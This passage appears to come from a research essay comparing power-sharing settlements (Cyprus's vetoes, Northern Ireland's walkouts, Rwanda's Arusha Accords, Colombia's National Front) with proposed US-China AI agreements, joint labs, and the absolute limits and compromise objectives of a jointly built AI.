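The countries could limit the danger by giving the enforcer a narrower job. It doesn't need the power to conquer anyone if it can disable the data centres of a country that cheats, which is close to the punishment the parties would carry out themselves under Plan A. Forethought also expects a deal could combine several mechanisms, so that each side keeps some ability to retaliate if the enforcer fails.

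Somebody would also have to repair and update the enforcer. If a joint US-China board did this, the board could split, as the one in Sarajevo has. An enforcer that needed the board's approval to act would then be as weak as a High Representative without backing. An enforcer that could act without approval would be harder to paralyse but also harder to correct.

The two countries could avoid Bosnia's other problem by letting the enforcer protect existing terms but never write new ones. NATO's soldiers in Bosnia had this narrower job, and they aren't blamed for the missing property law. If the enforcer could also fill gaps in the treaty, each government might leave the hard questions to it and then denounce the answers at home.

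Forethought is "fairly unsure" that enforcement would work but "more hopeful than not". It concedes that the methods might seem too strange for leaders to accept and would be largely untested early in an intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress it expects once AI improves AI. This timing is a problem because the countries need the enforcer before either has a decisive lead, when their AI may not yet be good enough to build one.

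### A government as guarantor for companies

A government can inspect its own companies' data centres, freeze their assets and send the police, and it will still exist in ten years. But it has to act before a company gains a decisive strategic advantage, because the company could then ignore a court order. To be an effective guarantor, a government would want inspectors inside the companies from the start and a way to shut down their systems.

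A government would probably want more than that in return. It could ask for first use of the joint system in defence and intelligence, a share of the profits, or a part of the compromise objective itself. Suppose, as before, that two equal companies each expect 40 from a dangerous race and have 100 to divide if they cooperate. A government could then ask for almost 20 of the 100 for its guarantee, and the companies would still rather cooperate than race. A government that can also forbid the race, or take over both companies, could ask for much more.

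The companies would therefore have to consider what the guarantor might do with its power, as Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus showed. A law that spelled out the government's share and let courts enforce the rest would give them some protection. But an American administration lasts four years, and the next one might reopen the terms or favour a company that the last one disliked. An agency with a fixed legal mandate would be more reliable than a promise from the White House, as long as Congress didn't change the mandate. Neither could guarantee anything to a Chinese company, which would have to ask Beijing for the same protection and accept whatever terms Beijing set.

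## Vetoes and deadlock

A guarantor may demand too much in return, lose interest or leave, so the parties to a settlement often want a protection they can use themselves. A mutual veto lets each party block decisions on the matters it values most, however few votes it has. Without one, a community with a fifth of the voters could always be outvoted.

The drawback of vetoes is that nothing changes when the parties disagree. A veto lets a minority block measures that would hurt it far more than they would help the majority, but also measures that would help the majority a great deal and barely affect the minority. Its holder can also use it as leverage, blocking a harmless measure until the others give way on something else.

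### What happens when nobody agrees

Who gains from a deadlock depends on the default rule, which sets what happens if the parties fail to agree. Suppose A and B govern together and must renew a 40 per cent tax every year. A wants to keep the rate at 40, B wants 20, and each prefers rates closer to the one it wants.

Party A wants to keep last year's tax rate of 40, and party B wants to cut it to 20. If last year's rate continues when they can't agree, A can wait and the rate stays at 40. If the tax lapses instead, the rate falls to zero, which is further from what A wants than from what B wants. Delay then hurts A more, so A will probably have to settle for something nearer to 20, even though both parties have the same wishes, votes and vetoes as before.

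### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

Greece and Turkey agreed on the outline of Cyprus's constitution in Zurich in 1959, a year before the island became independent from Britain. Neither Cypriot community had wanted this settlement. Most Greek Cypriot leaders had campaigned for union with Greece, and Turkish Cypriot leaders for partition.

The outline gave Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent of the seats in parliament, a share "fixed independently of statistical data", according to the text in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Basic Structure of the Republic of Cyprus*. Their share of the population would have earned them only ten of the fifty seats, as Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* points out. The 1960 constitution set fixed shares in other institutions too:

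| Institution | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 7 ministers | 3 ministers |
| House of Representatives | 35 seats | 15 seats |
| Civil service | 70% | 30% |
| Police and gendarmerie | 70% | 30% |
| Army of 2,000 | 60% | 40% |

The cabinet and the House decided most things by majority. But the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president each had a final veto over foreign affairs, defence and security. Taxes, election law and laws on town government needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and the Turkish Cypriot members, so eight of the fifty members could stop any tax.

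Taxes also had the harsher kind of default, since the colonial tax laws were due to expire soon after independence. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members refused to renew them for more than a short period. They were protesting because the government had not given Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent of civil service posts or set up the separate Turkish Cypriot town councils that the constitution required, and they had little objection to the taxes themselves. President Makarios told officials to go on collecting the taxes anyway, and the veto lost its leverage because it had depended on the majority obeying it.

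The constitution fixed the army's size and its ethnic shares, but not whether Greek and Turkish Cypriots would serve in the same units. Greek Cypriot leaders wanted a mixed army and Turkish Cypriot leaders wanted separate units, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*. When the cabinet decided on mixed units in October 1961, Vice-President Fazıl Küçük vetoed the plan, and President Makarios responded by not forming an army. Both communities were meanwhile training secret forces, so the default after the veto was two private armies rather than no soldiers.

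The constitutional court had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president from abroad, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff. In April 1963 it ruled against both sides' attempts to settle the dispute over town councils on their own terms, and Forsthoff resigned the following month.

On 30 November 1963, Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished both leaders' vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the town councils and cut the Turkish Cypriot share of the civil service to match their share of the population, according to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. In return, the vice-president would have stood in for the president when he was absent. Turkey rejected the proposals, and fighting broke out on 21 December. According to the Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question*, Küçük declared the constitution dead nine days later.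 Turkish Cypriots have not taken part in the government since.

The vetoes caused the deadlocks in Cyprus, but the two governments' accounts, which disagree about nearly everything else, both describe leaders who did not want to share a state. According to the Turkish account, Greek Cypriots objected to power-sharing as such, while the Cypriot account holds that Turkish Cypriot leaders were following Turkey's plan for partition. Leaders with those aims would probably have quarrelled under any voting rule. The vetoes made the quarrels worse because they covered things a new state can't do without, such as taxes and an army, and there was no tolerable arrangement to fall back on.

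### Northern Ireland's walkouts

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. In the ninety-member Assembly at Stormont, the largest party nominates the first minister, and the largest party on the other side normally nominates the deputy first minister, who has equal power. Most ministries go to parties in proportion to their seats, by a method called d'Hondt. The parties choose ministries one at a time. Before each choice, each party's number of seats is divided by one more than the number of ministries it already has, and the party with the highest result chooses next.

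Thirty members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, from at least two parties, can insist that a measure win support from both unionists and nationalists. In 2015, under an earlier version of this rule, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) blocked same-sex marriage after a narrow majority had voted for it. Resigning is a more powerful veto. If either the first minister or the deputy first minister resigns, the other loses office too, and the remaining ministers can't meet as an executive or take major new decisions (BBC News, *Stormont without NI leadership for third of its lifespan*, 2022).

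| No working executive | Days | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2000 | 109 | The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not given up its weapons |
| August and September 2001 | 1 each | The same dispute |
| October 2002–May 2007 | 1,666 | Police investigated an alleged republican spy ring at Stormont |
| January 2017–January 2020 | 1,097 | Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, left over a mismanaged energy scheme |
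| February 2022–February 2024 | 729 | The DUP left over trade rules agreed after Brexit |

The UK government ordered the suspensions of 2000 to 2002, when unionist leaders had resigned or were threatening to. FactCheckNI (2022) also counts 154 days in 2008 when Sinn Féin refused to attend meetings. In an update, it found that Northern Ireland had lacked a working executive for 41.5 per cent of the time between December 1999 and July 2023. Extending the same count to December 2026 gives about 38 per cent.

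The DUP's walkout in 2022 resembled the Cypriot tax strike. The party objected to checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. London and Brussels had agreed to these checks, and Stormont had no power to remove them. The party stopped the local government, including decisions on hospitals, to put pressure on London and Brussels.

#### The missing budget of 2026

The executive has survived since February 2024 but has decided little. The Irish Times' *For Northern Ireland, being a bit better than collapse* (2026) reports that other parties immediately rejected Finance Minister John O'Dowd's draft budget, and that several ministers have complained that colleagues keep their policy papers off the agenda. More than 540,000 people, in a population of about 1.9 million, are waiting for a first appointment with a hospital consultant. The think tank Pivotal called the lack of a budget "catastrophic"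 for public services and said that about 40 per cent of planned social homes had stalled, The Irish Times' *Stormont failure to agree budget is 'catastrophic'* (2026) reported.

Since the end of July, a default rule has allowed civil servants to spend only 95 per cent of last year's budget, according to 4ni's *O'Toole* (2026). The rule is sensible on paper because it hurts every minister's department, so every party should want to end the restriction.

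In practice, the parties may expect London either to pay more or to take the blame for cuts. If so, the 95 per cent rule frightens them much less. *A choice, not a crisis* (2026), from the Northern Irish politics site Slugger O'Toole, reports that by late October London had offered £1.5 billion and O'Dowd wanted more money before agreeing a budget. By 19 November Chris Bryant, the British minister responsible, was reportedly close to imposing a budget, and the parties were still united against him. Slugger O'Toole's *The Budget deadlock* (2026) asks whether they were bluffing. Bosnian politicians have relied on their High Representative in much the same way.

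The poor results could also make the next walkout easier. A paper from University College London's Constitution Unit argues that parties would suffer more politically for collapsing institutions that visibly worked (Slugger O'Toole, *New report improving government in Northern Ireland*, 2026). Two DUP politicians have called on the party to withdraw its deputy first minister to force out Sinn Féin's first minister, Michelle O'Neill (The Irish Times, *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont*, 2026). So far the party has not done it, and an election is due in May 2027.

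### Why Belgium could wait

Belgium went 541 days without a new government after its June 2010 election, and life carried on much as usual. The old ministers stayed on as caretakers and even sent fighter jets to Libya. Parliament released money each month at roughly the previous year's rate, and regional governments kept running schools and public transport.

Belgium's deadlock did little harm because government carried on almost as normal without an agreement. No party could cut off the others' money by refusing to agree, and none had an armed wing. The lack of pressure probably also helped the deadlock last so long. In late November 2011, as Belgium's borrowing costs were rising, Standard & Poor's cut the country's credit rating. The negotiators agreed on a budget the next day and formed a government within two weeks.

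When the default outcome is mild, deadlock does little harm but lasts longer. A harsh default pushes the parties to settle but does more damage if they don't. Northern Ireland has had some of both problems, with a default that harms the public more than the politicians.

### Lijphart and Horowitz

Lijphart knew that vetoes could cause paralysis, but *Democracy in Plural Societies* argues that each side will use its veto sparingly because the other has one too, and that a community feels safe enough to compromise when it knows it can block a threat. Lijphart's original example was the Netherlands, where Catholic, Protestant and secular blocs shared power peacefully from 1917 until their differences faded in the 1960s. Critics answer that Dutch Catholics and Protestants were never close to civil war. Northern Ireland is a harder test, and large-scale violence has not returned there even during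 the years without an executive.

The political scientist Donald Horowitz doubted that guaranteed shares would produce moderate leaders. *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) describes how politicians who depend on one group's votes face rivals within it who accuse them of selling out. Northern Ireland offers evidence for this. The moderate unionists and nationalists who led the 1998 negotiations had lost first place in their communities to the DUP and Sinn Féin by 2003. Defenders of power-sharing reply that both parties had to become more moderate to govern, and in 2007 the DUP's Ian Paisley did take office alongside Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander.

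Horowitz would rather make politicians need votes from other groups. One method is to let voters rank the candidates. Suppose a hardliner from the majority gets 45 per cent of first choices, a moderate from the majority 35, and a minority candidate 20. Under ordinary rules the hardliner wins. With ranked voting, the minority candidate is eliminated, and if those voters' second choices go to the moderate, the moderate wins by 55 to 45 and has a reason to keep the minority's support. Nigeria's 1979 constitution used another method, requiring a president to win at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states.

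The record of these methods is short and mixed. The winner of Nigeria's 1979 presidential election had support in several regions, but soldiers overthrew the government four years later. Fiji adopted ranked voting in 1997 and had a coup in 2000, although Horowitz could fairly object that most parliamentary seats were still reserved for particular ethnic groups. Ranked voting also does little where one group is large enough to win alone. In Cyprus, a Greek Cypriot hardliner with two-thirds of the Greek Cypriot vote could have won a single island-wide election without any Turkish Cypriot support.

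Cammett and Malesky (2012), in *Power Sharing in Postconflict Societies*, tested the parts of power-sharing separately on 53 civil war settlements. They expected minority vetoes to cause stalemate and brinkmanship. Five of the twelve settlements with such vetoes broke down (42 per cent), compared with 25 of all 53 (47 per cent). After allowing for other differences, vetoes were associated with a 42 per cent lower risk of renewed war. But with so few cases, the result is compatible with anything from an 80 per cent reduction to an increase of nearly 70 per cent. Every settlement with a veto also had some other form of power-sharing.

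Fixed shares of civil service jobs, which caused so much trouble in Cyprus, were associated with a 76 per cent higher risk, though that could easily be due to chance. The only political arrangement with a statistically significant benefit, though a weak one, was an election system in which people vote for a party's whole list instead of individual candidates.

Like most of the earlier civil war studies, this one measures only whether war resumed. That is a fair test of Lijphart's ideas, because his main aim was stability, but it can't show whether a government with vetoes can act in time.

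### A laboratory with two owners

Acting in time would matter a great deal to a jointly run AI laboratory. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek. They think AI disarmament is hopeless because countries would have to give up AI's enormous civilian benefits. But a model is code, so a leader can share it at almost no cost and let its rival catch up at once. The leader might, however, secretly keep a better model. If the joint lab is always the best in the world, neither country has to worry about this.

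The lab would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would get roughly equal computing power to run their versions. This is closer to a resource split than to a compromise objective. Like self-rule in a consociation, it would keep many arguments about values away from the joint board, though some would remain because the base model's training influences both versions.

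Goldstein and Salib do not discuss how the lab would make decisions. Both governments would surely want a veto over the largest training runs and over any change in how the chips are divided. Those vetoes would work as they do in a cabinet, except that each delay would shrink the lab's lead over its competitors. If the lab starts six months ahead and each dispute delays it by a month, its lead will be gone after six disputes. Neither country would then have a reason to join, since either might do better with an outside company.

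The country with stronger companies outside the lab, probably the United States, could also wait longer in any dispute, as B could in the tax example. Goldstein and Salib want both governments to put their AI investments into the joint lab, which would reduce this advantage by weakening both countries' alternatives.

The lab would do better with different defaults for different decisions. Money and computing time could continue at last year's level, as in Belgium, so that nobody gains by withholding them. A training run that one side considers dangerous should probably not start until the dispute is settled, because a mistake might be impossible to undo. But China could then block a harmless run until the United States relaxed its chip export controls, much as Turkish Cypriot members blocked taxes over civil service jobs. The board could require whoever blocks a run to name a specific danger.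 A technical panel that both sides had agreed on could then judge within two weeks whether the danger is real. The panel would need more standing with both governments than Forsthoff's court had.

Horowitz's remedy might also help. If the lab's director needed votes from both countries' board members to be reappointed, an engineer who pleased only one government would not keep the job as director.

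### Limits in place of votes

An AI system with a compromise objective chooses whichever option scores highest. The parties don't vote on the choice, and one with a small weight could lose something it values above everything else. The nearest thing to a veto is a limit on what the system may do that applies regardless of the score.

Unlike a cabinet veto, this kind of limit can't be used as a threat in an unrelated dispute, because it applies automatically and only to the actions it describes, so nothing equivalent to the DUP's walkout could happen. The disadvantage is that nobody can waive the limit when it turns out to be foolish.

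Suppose A and B have each given their joint system two absolute limits, and it has to choose one response to an epidemic:

| Action | Lives saved | Limit it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everybody by law | 100,000 | A's: never force treatment on anyone |
| Offer the vaccine to volunteers | 70,000 | B's: never do anything that might kill somebody |
| Trace infections through phone records | 40,000 | A's: never search private data |
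| Close the border between A and B | 20,000 | B's: never restrict trade |
| Do nothing | 0 | None |

Each limit sounds reasonable, but together they allow the system only to do nothing, even though both parties would rather it offered the vaccine to volunteers. B wrote its limit to prevent reckless experiments, but the limit also rules out the vaccine, because the vaccine might kill one person in a million, or about 100 out of 100 million volunteers. Adding a limit against letting preventable deaths happen would forbid doing nothing as well, and the system would have no permitted option.

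The danger of deadlock grows quickly with the number of limits. If a system has 1,000 possible actions and each limit independently rules out 30 per cent of them, ten limits leave about 28 actions and twenty leave fewer than one. Real limits would overlap, so the decline would be slower. But limits that forbid any risk at all would rule out even more, since almost every action has some tiny chance of causing almost any harm.

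Inaction is also a default rule, and it favours whichever party is happiest with the status quo. It may be unclear what counts as inaction. If an AI system already runs the hospitals, "doing nothing" could mean keeping them open or abandoning the patients, so its builders would have to specify a safe way for it to continue operating.

A threshold would solve the problem in the table. If B forbade only treatments with more than a one-in-100,000 risk of death, the system could offer the vaccine. The builders could also set a penalty for breaking a limit. If forcing treatment on people counted as a loss of 50,000 lives, compulsory vaccination would score 50,000 and the voluntary programme 70,000, so the system would choose the voluntary one. But any finite penalty can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. In an epidemic ten times as bad, compulsion would score 950,000 against 700,000,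 and the system would override A's limit on forced treatment.

Nash's product offers something in between, because it falls towards zero as either party's gain does. A system that maximised it would sacrifice a party less readily the worse that party was already doing, but could still allow small losses. It would protect only a party's overall gain, not specific interests such as religious freedom.

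The builders would probably want a few absolute limits anyway, such as a ban on helping one of them attack the other. The system could nearly always obey that ban and still have plenty of useful things to do. But each builder will be tempted to ask for many more limits, since adding one seems to have no downside for it during the negotiations. The builders could discourage this by requiring each of them to give up some of its weight for every limit it adds.

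## Parties left out of the deal

Vetoes and limits protect only the parties that sign. The founders of a settlement also have to decide whom to admit. Each new member wants a share and perhaps a veto, which makes agreement harder, but a party left out may attack the deal, undermine it or be harmed by it.

Suppose the founders of a deal care only about whether it survives. Inviting another party carries a 10 per cent chance that its demands will end the talks, but the party would keep to the deal once inside. The founders should invite it if it has a 30 per cent chance of wrecking the deal from outside, but leave it out if that chance is only 2 per cent. By this reasoning, they would never include a party with no power to do harm, however badly the deal treats it.

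### Stedman's spoilers

Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), the later version of an influential 1997 article, defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Nearly every peace agreement creates some, because warring parties rarely all want peace at the same time or on the same terms. Inside spoilers sign the agreement but fail to carry it out, complying just enough to seem sincere. Outside spoilers tend to use open violence, such as murdering moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in talks.

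Spoilers also differ in what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, and the other parties can meet it. A total spoiler wants all power and won't change its mind, so the peacemakers have to defeat it or make it too weak to wreck the settlement. A greedy spoiler wants more when demanding more is easy and safe, and less when it is difficult and risky. The peacemakers have to give it some concessions and set a firm limit on further demands.

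Outside powers can offer a spoiler what it wants, try to persuade it to follow accepted rules of behaviour, or coerce it. One form of coercion is the "departing train", in which the peace process goes ahead on a fixed date whether or not the spoiler has joined. The UN used this approach in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge boycotted the election.

Types of spoiler are much easier to tell apart in hindsight than during a peace process. Mozambique's Renamo rebels were so brutal that people called them the Khmer Rouge of Africa, and they stalled and threatened to return to war. But after the UN met some costly demands, they accepted defeat in an election and disarmed. In Angola, Savimbi's return to war after the 1992 election led to about 300,000 deaths.

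### Rwanda's Arusha Accords

Rwanda's civil war began in October 1990, when the Rwandese Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army drawn mainly from Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. It was fighting the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose inner circle were Hutu from the north. The two sides negotiated in Arusha, Tanzania, and signed a final agreement in August 1993. They had settled the division of posts that January, in the Government of Rwanda and Rwandese Patriotic Front's *Protocol of Agreement on Power-Sharing*:

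| Party | Government posts | Assembly seats |
|---|---|---|
| MRND, Habyarimana's party | 5, including defence | 11 |
| RPF | 5, including interior | 11 |
| MDR, the main opposition party | 4, including prime minister | 11 |
| PSD, opposition | 3, including finance | 11 |
| PL, opposition | 3, including justice | 11 |
| PDC, a small Christian Democratic party | 1 | 4 |
| Other registered parties | None | 1 each |

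Habyarimana would remain president but lose most of his powers to the cabinet, where his party had previously held nine posts. The government would supply 60 per cent of the troops in a joint army, and the two sides would share the command equally. Human Rights Watch's *Choosing War* reports that the new army and police would have 25,000 members, while the two existing forces had more than 50,000, so at least half would have to leave.

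The Arusha Accords gave nothing to the Coalition for the Defence of the Republic (CDR), a Hutu extremist party. The smaller parties could take their single seats only if they renounced violence and ethnic discrimination, and the government and the RPF would judge whether they had. Stettenheim, in *The Arusha Accords and the Failure of International Intervention in Rwanda*, describes how the Tanzanian mediator and foreign observers pressed the RPF to let the CDR into the government. One diplomat argued that it was better to have the party inside the tent than outside threatening to burn it down. The RPF replied that the extremists were determined to destroy any power-sharing deal. It wanted to form the new government and joint army quickly so they could contain the extremists.

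Many people inside the state also stood to lose. Senior officers would be among the first to leave the army, and local officials could lose their jobs in a review. Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, whom an international court later convicted of genocide, opposed the accords completely. Habyarimana signed only after foreign donors threatened to cut off funding to his government. Stedman classes Habyarimana as an inside spoiler and the CDR as an outside one. The UN's threat to withdraw its peacekeepers put pressure on Habyarimana to comply but encouraged the CDR.

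In October 1993, Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi murdered the country's newly elected Hutu president, and about 300,000 Hutu refugees fled to Rwanda. Extremists used the murder as proof that the RPF could not be trusted. The opposition parties had begun to split, and their quarrels blocked the new government in January 1994. On 6 April, somebody shot down Habyarimana's plane. Extremists in the army and the party militias immediately began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu. By the time the RPF won the war in July, the extremists had murdered at least half a million Tutsi and thousands of Hutu opponents, according to Human Rights Watch. Stedman puts the total above 800,000.

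Some scholars argue that the extremists might have held back if given a stake in the government. Stettenheim calls this unprovable, but notes that the extremists argued hard for the CDR's inclusion before they lost interest in the talks. Stronger evidence suggests that a stake would not have restrained them. The accords gave the MRND the presidency and the defence ministry, yet several of its leaders helped to organise the genocide. The army had also ordered its units to list supposed RPF "accomplices" in the autumn of 1992, months before the negotiators divided the posts.

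The accords were only one source of the extremists' support. An RPF offensive in February 1993 had turned many moderate Hutu against the rebels and helped raise the number of displaced people to about a million. Income per head had fallen from $320 in 1989 to $200 in 1993. *Structural violence and the struggle for state power in Rwanda* criticises the accords for dividing power among elites while leaving poverty, inequality and impunity unchanged. The clearest mistake over membership was timing. The negotiators threatened the position of armed men who still controlled much of the state, when the joint army meant to restrain them did not yet exist.

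### Colombia's National Front

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives made a deal that excluded everybody else for sixteen years. Their supporters had fought a civil war, La Violencia, that killed about 200,000 people, most of them after 1948. The party leaders joined forces against the military ruler, General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, and voters approved their National Front in 1957. From 1958 to 1974, the two parties alternated four-year terms in the presidency. They split the cabinet, Congress and civil service equally, however people voted.

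The killing between Liberals and Conservatives had largely stopped by the mid-1960s. But other parties could not hold office under their own names, and new insurgencies were growing. The two largest, the FARC and the ELN, both date from 1964. Rojas ran for president in 1970 as a Conservative and narrowly lost to the Front's official candidate. His supporters alleged fraud, and some of them helped found another guerrilla group, M-19, named after the date of the election, 19 April.

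M-19 is the clearest example of an insurgency that the Front provoked. The FARC grew out of communist peasant groups that had armed themselves during La Violencia, before the Front existed, and Cuba inspired the ELN's founders. Unequal land ownership, and later the cocaine trade, would probably have sustained rebels even under a more open system. Still, the Front made it easy to argue that elections changed nothing. M-19 disarmed in 1990, and its new party won more than a quarter of the elected seats in the assembly that wrote the 1991 constitution. The FARC did not make peace until 2016.

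### Posts for leaders or reforms for everyone

The terms signatories give each other may affect how much armed groups outside the agreement fight. *Peace for our time?* (Ottmann, 2020) followed 65 settlements signed between 1989 and 2006 in 29 African and Asian countries, for up to five years each. Over the five years, monthly deaths in battles between signatories fell from more than 1,200 to about 200, while those in battles between signatories and outside groups fell only from about 800 to 500.

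Ottmann separated posts for individual rebel leaders from structural reforms, meaning regional autonomy, reserved seats in parliament and proportional elections. Ottmann's model predicts 27 deaths a month in fighting with outsiders where rebels held no ministries, 19 where they held two and 10 where they held six. Predicted deaths rise with the number of reforms, from 13 a month with none to 30 with one and 76 with two. The last figure is very uncertain because few settlements had more than one reform at a time.

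Ottmann argues that a ministry gives a former rebel leader money and jobs to hand out, which the leader can use to keep fighters loyal and make joining a new rebellion less attractive. Reforms spread power more widely, which leaves the signatories with less to spend and makes it easier for their rivals to organise. If this is right, a settlement that looks more inclusive can bring more violence from groups outside it.

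Governments may also grant reforms where they already expect trouble. Ottmann partly deals with this by comparing each country with itself over time. Within a country, each extra ministry is associated with about 9 per cent fewer deaths and each extra reform with about 54 per cent more. This comparison rules out fixed differences between countries as the explanation, but a government might still grant autonomy because it expects a new rebellion. The study also counts only battle deaths, so it would miss a massacre of civilians such as Rwanda's.

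The results fit awkwardly with Johnson's earlier finding that constitutional guarantees, such as reserved seats, did far more than temporary coalitions to end fighting between the signatories. Reserved seats might reassure the rebels who signed but also help those who didn't. Buying loyalty with ministries also works only while the money lasts. Ottmann cites South Sudan, where former rebel leaders kept ethnic tensions down by distributing money during the power-sharing period before independence. The country's civil war began after the government had shut down its oil production for more than a year.

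### New firms and old cartels

An outsider can also ruin a deal without attacking anybody. Suppose the members of a cartel can make a product for $10 and agree to sell it at $15. A newcomer with costs of $13 could not survive if the members competed with each other, but it can make a profit at the cartel's price. The higher the cartel sets its price, the more newcomers it attracts.

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed studies of cartels and concluded that new entrants and changing market conditions were bigger threats to cartels than cheating. European and Japanese producers of vitamin C fixed prices from 1991, but Chinese manufacturers undercut them and the cartel broke up in 1995. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985, partly because high prices had made it worthwhile to drill in Alaska and the North Sea. Cartels that last often have a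 way to keep newcomers out, such as a patent, a tariff or, in De Beers' case, control over the supply of diamonds.

AI builders that agreed to slow down would face the same problem. An outsider two years behind will catch up in four years if the members halve their pace, and in two if they stop. The members would have to respond or give up the deal, even though the outsider would not be a spoiler in Stedman's sense, since it uses no violence.

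### Outsiders who could break an AI deal

Some outsiders could wreck an agreement between the leading builders, and others could only suffer from it.

| Outsider | What it could do to the deal | What the deal could do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Later builders | Catch up while the members hold back | Forbid them to compete |
| Makers of open-weight models, which anybody can download | Publish a model that others can build on and nobody can recall | Stop them from publishing |
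| States with chip factories or nuclear weapons | Divert chips, or threaten data centres | Subject them to an AI whose goals they had no part in choosing |
| Most other states | Host a hidden project, if somebody supplies the chips | The same |
| People whom no builder represents | Very little | The same, with no government to object for them |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes binding many countries while giving very few of them control. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than give an AI a compromise objective, but its founders would face the same choice about membership. The United States and China would at first be the only members of an executive council, which other powerful states might join later. Meanwhile, as many countries as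 possible would sign the agreement and accept its rules.

The drafters want few parties on the council so that it can change the rules quickly. If every member has to approve a change, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, a council of two will pass 81 per cent of changes and a council of ten only 35 per cent.

Scher and colleagues also argue that two countries can't halt AI by themselves. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore propose that the coalition offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, sanction those that refuse, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort. To keep new builders out, it would ban the largest training runs and prohibit anyone from keeping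 more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Controlling the supply of chips would serve the same purpose as De Beers' control of diamonds, as long as training a dangerous model still took thousands of chips.

Open-weight models weaken this barrier, because the coalition cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. A newcomer could build on that model and would need fewer chips to go further. It is therefore worth bringing in the makers of such models before they publish something close to the frontier. A halt would also leave many researchers without their old work, and an outside project could hire them, much as new rebel groups recruit soldiers whom a peace agreement has left with nothing.

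Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the risks. That is plausible for a halt, since its main benefit, avoiding a catastrophe, goes to everybody, but less plausible for a compromise objective. A state whose goals have no weight in the objective would be asked to give up its own AI so that two other powers could divide the future between them. The founders would probably have to offer it a share. Because weights follow bargaining power, the states able to do the most damage would get the largest shares.

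But giving outsiders a share for joining can create more outsiders. If every builder that reaches the frontier gets a share worth 5, and it costs 2 to get there, companies will race to the frontier just to claim one. The founders could avoid this by setting a cut-off date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a bomb before 1967. India, which called the treaty discriminatory and never joined, tested its first bomb in 1974. A cut-off removes the reward for arriving late, but the members then need another way to deal with any latecomers.

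### Outsiders who could only be wronged

Founders who care only about stability have no reason to give anything to people who can't threaten the deal. A government on the council may not represent these people, even if they are its citizens. This problem differs from that of spoilers, and better inspections or tougher sanctions would not solve it. Colombia's party leaders could ignore voters who supported neither party, at least until some of those voters took up arms, but most people left out of an AI deal could never become dangerous enough to force the founders to reopen it.

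The builders might lose very little by including the parties left out. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each get 5,000 units of resources, and utility is logarithmic. If the rest of the world would otherwise have one unit and the two countries each gave it 50, their utility would fall from 3.699 to 3.695, while the rest of the world's would rise from 0 to about 2. A builder with linear utility would lose 1 per cent of what it had, which is still a small loss.

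A guaranteed share of resources would protect outsiders better than a small weight in the AI's objective, which might get them nothing. Somebody would also have to decide what the outsiders want, and the AI's builders would be tempted to make that decision themselves.

In ordinary politics, a weak group can lose its share whenever stronger groups change their minds. After a full merger, an AI's builders could not act on a change of mind, so people without power would need allies among them only once, while the builders were writing the AI's objective.

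## Revising and ending a settlement

Builders who write an AI's objective only once must either get it right the first time or leave themselves a way to change it. The parties to a political settlement can make its terms permanent, promise to review them on a certain date, or let them expire. If the parties later fail to agree on new terms, permanent terms stay in force, terms under review usually do too, and expired terms no longer bind anyone.

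Whether a settlement is permanent, ends on a fixed date or comes up for review affects how the parties behave long before it ends or changes. Permanent terms make everyone bargain hard at the start, and a party that later finds them intolerable has to break them. Nobody could legally amend the basic articles of Cyprus's 1960 constitution, so a Greek Cypriot leader who wanted to abolish the vetoes had to attack the settlement itself. A fixed end date makes signing less frightening, which may have helped Colombia's two main parties accept their sixteen-year pact, but it also gives each side a reason to prepare for what follows. A promised review lets an unhappy party wait instead of rebelling, as long as the review happens. Lebanon's Muslim leaders accepted the six-to-five ratio until a new census, which never came, and the ratio changed only after a civil war.

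### How long constitutions last

The largest body of evidence on revision comes from national constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, uses data on about 900 of them, going back to 1789, and finds that only half last more than 19 years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gives an average of 17 years. The book's figure is probably higher because its method allows for constitutions still in force.

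Elkins and colleagues think of a constitution as a bargain that powerful groups keep reconsidering. When a war, an economic crisis or an ambitious leader upsets the balance between them, the groups can amend the text, persuade a court to reinterpret it, or replace it. They replace it when that looks easier than amending it. Elkins and colleagues treat ambitious leaders as a principal threat in the 2007 version of their paper.

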